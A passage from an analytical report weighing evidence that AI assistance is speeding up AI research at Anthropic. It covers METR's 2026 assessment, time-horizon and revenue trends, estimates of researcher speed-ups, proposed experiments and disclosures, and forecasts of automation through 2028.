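nostalgebraist's explanation fits the timing well, but METR had data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The two explanations are also compatible. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so a new method could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could now be sustaining it.

The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers somewhat supports this explanation. But METR also lists reasons why its estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

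Finally, AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress on a benchmark could double in speed while progress on planning or choosing research questions hardly changed.

### Time horizons and real work

METR's time horizons also show faster progress. METR used to estimate that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Tadepalli's later estimate is a little slower, with a doubling every 131 days, or nearly sevenfold growth a year.

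These doubling times are less precise than they look, because the best models can now do many of METR's hardest tasks. Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Measurements this noisy can show rapid growth over several years, but not whether the growth rate changed last spring.

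Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mainly objects that benchmarks leave out the mess of real work. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they favour clear-cut ones. Naam reports that the time horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of runaway progress, would predict.

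Naam's argument doesn't directly contradict METR's result. He uses almost no data from Anthropic because it hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has. Progress on Anthropic's benchmarks could have doubled in speed while OpenAI's agents improved slowly at real research. Still, a loop that runs without people needs the skills Naam measures, so his data are a good reason not to extrapolate from benchmarks alone.

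Revenue covers a much broader range of work, since customers pay for whatever they find useful. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate changes. For example, if one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 10 and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 6.6-fold in the third. The revenue figures are therefore weak evidence that AI's improvement is accelerating, though they are good evidence that AI is useful.

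### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

The first step separates software from training compute. Compute didn't grow faster, so software has to account for the entire acceleration. To double the overall rate of progress, software would now have to improve three times as fast if it had been responsible for half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it had been responsible for two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

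The second step accounts for the compute that experiments need. Cotra assumes that researchers and compute matter equally, so the speed of research grows as the square root of the amount of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the boost from AI has to be even larger, perhaps tenfold.

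Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold boost that Anthropic employees report. The agreement adds little support, because Infobae reports that METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence. The answers came from informal polls that took little effort to answer, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Code output suggests a smaller boost. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses the same figure to argue that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming code quality hasn't changed, but others at METR disagree.

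A twofold boost isn't enough to double the pace, but it would almost be enough for the low end of METR's range. By Cotra's method, an overall acceleration of 1.3 requires software to improve 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast, which takes 2.1 to 2.6 times as much labour. Cotra's figure also depends on weighting compute and labour equally. If compute counts for two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guess, labour has to rise by the cube of the software speed-up instead of the square. Cotra's two- to threefold software speed-up would then require 8 to 27 times as much labour.

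Sustaining the faster pace also requires the boost from AI to keep growing. Suppose tripling both staff and research compute every year had kept software improving steadily. For software to keep improving twice as fast, total research effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If labour and compute have equal weight and compute still triples, effective labour has to grow 27-fold a year. Hiring triples it, so the boost from AI has to grow ninefold a year, which means doubling about every four months.

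If AI's boost levelled off at tenfold, progress would gradually fall back towards its old rate. We can therefore predict future progress better from whether the boost is still growing than from its present size.

### What a doubled pace can and can't show

METR's result is evidence against an early slowdown. If diminishing returns or scarce compute were already strong enough to cancel AI's help, Anthropic's progress shouldn't have accelerated while AI was taking on more of the research. The result also counts somewhat against the tightest compute bottlenecks. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited AI labour could at most double the speed of software research on the same chips, and doubling overall progress requires a larger software speedup than that. This isn't conclusive, because the bottom of METR's range is well within that limit.

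But the result doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself. Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout the period, and nobody knows what would have happened without them.

METR's figures give a rough estimate of the loop's strength. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38 percent of current progress. If the loop has had time to settle, its strength equals this share, or about 0.4. If half of the earlier progress came from training compute, the software loop alone has a strength of about 0.5. Both estimates are well below the threshold of 1, though the true strength would be higher if some of the effects were still building up.

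These figures are close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56, but they rely on METR's 80 percent figure, which is uncertain. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the first figure would fall to about 0.24.

### What each view predicts

Separating an early slowdown from a speed-up that ends after a few years makes the views easier to tell apart. Neither is a self-sustaining acceleration, but they would look different until the speed-up ends.

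| Observation | Early slowdown | Temporary speed-up | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency takes to double, with staff and compute fixed | Gets longer from the start | Gets shorter, then longer | Keeps getting shorter |
| Research effort needed for each further doubling, including AI labour | More than twice as much as for the last | Less than twice as much at first, more than twice later | Less than twice as much as for the last |
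| Generation time | Hardly falls | Falls to a minimum | Keeps falling, unless gains per round keep growing |
| Effect of slower growth in compute | Progress soon slows and stays slow | Progress slows as the software gains run out | Progress is slower at first but still accelerates |
| Progress on tasks that are hard to check | Falls further behind | Improves for a while, then stalls | Catches up as AI learns the work people still do |

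The first row matters most but has the least evidence, because AI companies keep adding people and chips. The second row is easier to study, but the answer depends on how much research an hour of AI labour is worth.

Anthropic finished three unreleased models within about four months, but we can't infer generation times from that alone. Developers train several models at once, and one model may be a further-trained version of another. dprkay suspects that two of the three share their main training phase with public models. To measure generation times, we would have to know when work on each model began and whether it used results from the previous one.

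Slower growth in compute would provide a natural test of how much algorithmic progress depends on it. If a chip shortage hit one developer much harder than another, we could compare how much their algorithms improved afterwards. The comparison would need several years, because a developer can keep making progress for a while with ideas it has already tested. A company short of chips might also borrow methods from its rivals, which would make compute seem less important than it is.

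The last row matters most for full automation. Acceleration in mathematics and coding alone would be consistent with either of the last two columns. Faster progress in choosing research questions would be much stronger evidence for self-sustaining acceleration, because people still do most of that work.

### Experiments that could separate researchers from compute

Ho and Whitfill called for experiments because the historical data can't settle the dispute. Companies usually add researchers and compute together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. A company could instead give similar teams the same research problem and change one input at a time. Some teams would get more researchers or agents, others more or less compute, and the company would compare how much each team improved a model's efficiency.

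The changes would have to be large. The table shows how fast research would go in the standard model, relative to a normal team's pace, if researchers and compute start out equally important.

| σ | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 100 times | Same researchers, 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | 0.30 |

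Doubling the number of researchers would hardly distinguish the three cases, because ordinary differences between teams are larger than the gap between 1.33 and 1.46. A hundredfold change would distinguish them easily. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it could run a hundred times as many agents or cut a team's compute by a factor of a hundred.

Even this experiment could mislead. A team with few chips may rely on ideas that other teams tested with many, which would make compute seem easier to replace than it is. A short experiment could also underestimate how well researchers would adapt to having fewer chips. Keeping the teams apart for several months would help, but it would be expensive.

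A company could also test the loop itself by keeping two teams at the same size and with the same compute for several years, and giving only one of them each new AI model. If that team's efficiency doubled in less time each round, the acceleration would be sustaining itself without extra people or chips. In this report's example of an accelerating loop, the first doubling takes 6 months and the second takes 5.6. In the fading loop, the second takes 6.9. The second doublings differ by only about six weeks, which is easy to miss in one team, so the experiment would need many teams or more rounds.

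People may also refuse to take part, and a similar problem affected METR's (2026) experiments on software developers. Its second study recruited 10 developers from the first and 47 new ones, paid them $50 an hour and asked them to specify each task in advance. As AI became common, severe selection effects made the results hard to interpret. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. AI researchers who depend heavily on the latest model would likewise have reason to avoid a team without it.

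### Data that companies could publish

Companies could settle part of the dispute without new experiments. Zvi lists the data that Anthropic showed METR, including staff numbers, training compute, spending on AI agents, and the history of improvements in algorithms, data efficiency and inference. Together, these data would allow much better estimates of r than counts of published papers or guesses about a company's budget.

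The most useful figures would be yearly growth rates for:

- human research staff
- compute for running AI researchers, and separately for experiments
- the efficiency of training and inference at a fixed level of performance
- the length of real research tasks that agents complete without help

Companies could publish these figures without giving away their best algorithms, because rivals would learn much less from a growth rate than from the method behind it. Rivals might still learn which kind of research is most productive. If that risk is too great for companies, an outside group could see the full data and publish the results, as METR did, but with fewer redactions. Companies could also report generation times, as Ord wants leading developers to do.

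Definitions would have to stay the same from year to year. A company that counted only its largest training runs one year and every experiment the next could create an apparent speed-up or slowdown. Publishing results for failed and unreleased models would also be important, because companies tend to release the models that worked.

### Why present measurements can't settle the long run

Ord warns that even perfect measurements of present growth can't show how it will end.

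Suppose two loops both have β at 0.4 and λ at 0.5, but efficiency can grow without limit in the first, while in the second it follows an S-curve toward a ceiling ten thousand times above the starting level. After efficiency has risen tenfold, both loops are growing about 26 percent faster than at the start, and their growth rates differ by only 0.1 percent, too little for any measurement available at that point to detect. After a thousandfold gain, the rates differ by 10 percent. The first loop then continues to a singularity, while the second soon starts to slow down.

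Evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration today wouldn't prove that the acceleration will last. A slowdown over a year or two wouldn't rule out a later acceleration either, since AI might not yet be able to do an essential task. But current measurements are still useful for predicting the next few years. Whether r is 0.5 or 2 now matters a great deal to whether AI could improve a hundredfold soon, even if we know nothing about the final ceiling.

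### Forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Most forecasts published after METR's assessment expect rapid change. Cotra calculated on 6 November 2026 that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration kept compounding. Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that AI's boost to researchers keeps growing very quickly. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but says it could take longer if there are bottlenecks or the estimates are wrong.

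Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on the share of its research done by AI. He expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028. Even full automation by these dates would not guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration.

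*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. It treated the speed-up as temporary, but its author still gave a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence. METR's assessment found no such slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026, though it used a different measure and the forecast also covers 2027.

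Recent forecasts of small effects have been inaccurate. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Naam, however, thinks the best-known forecasts of rapid progress are failing on real work. In some of them, AI completes tasks in 2027 that would take a person years, so companies' records of unaided research could show within about a year whether he is right.
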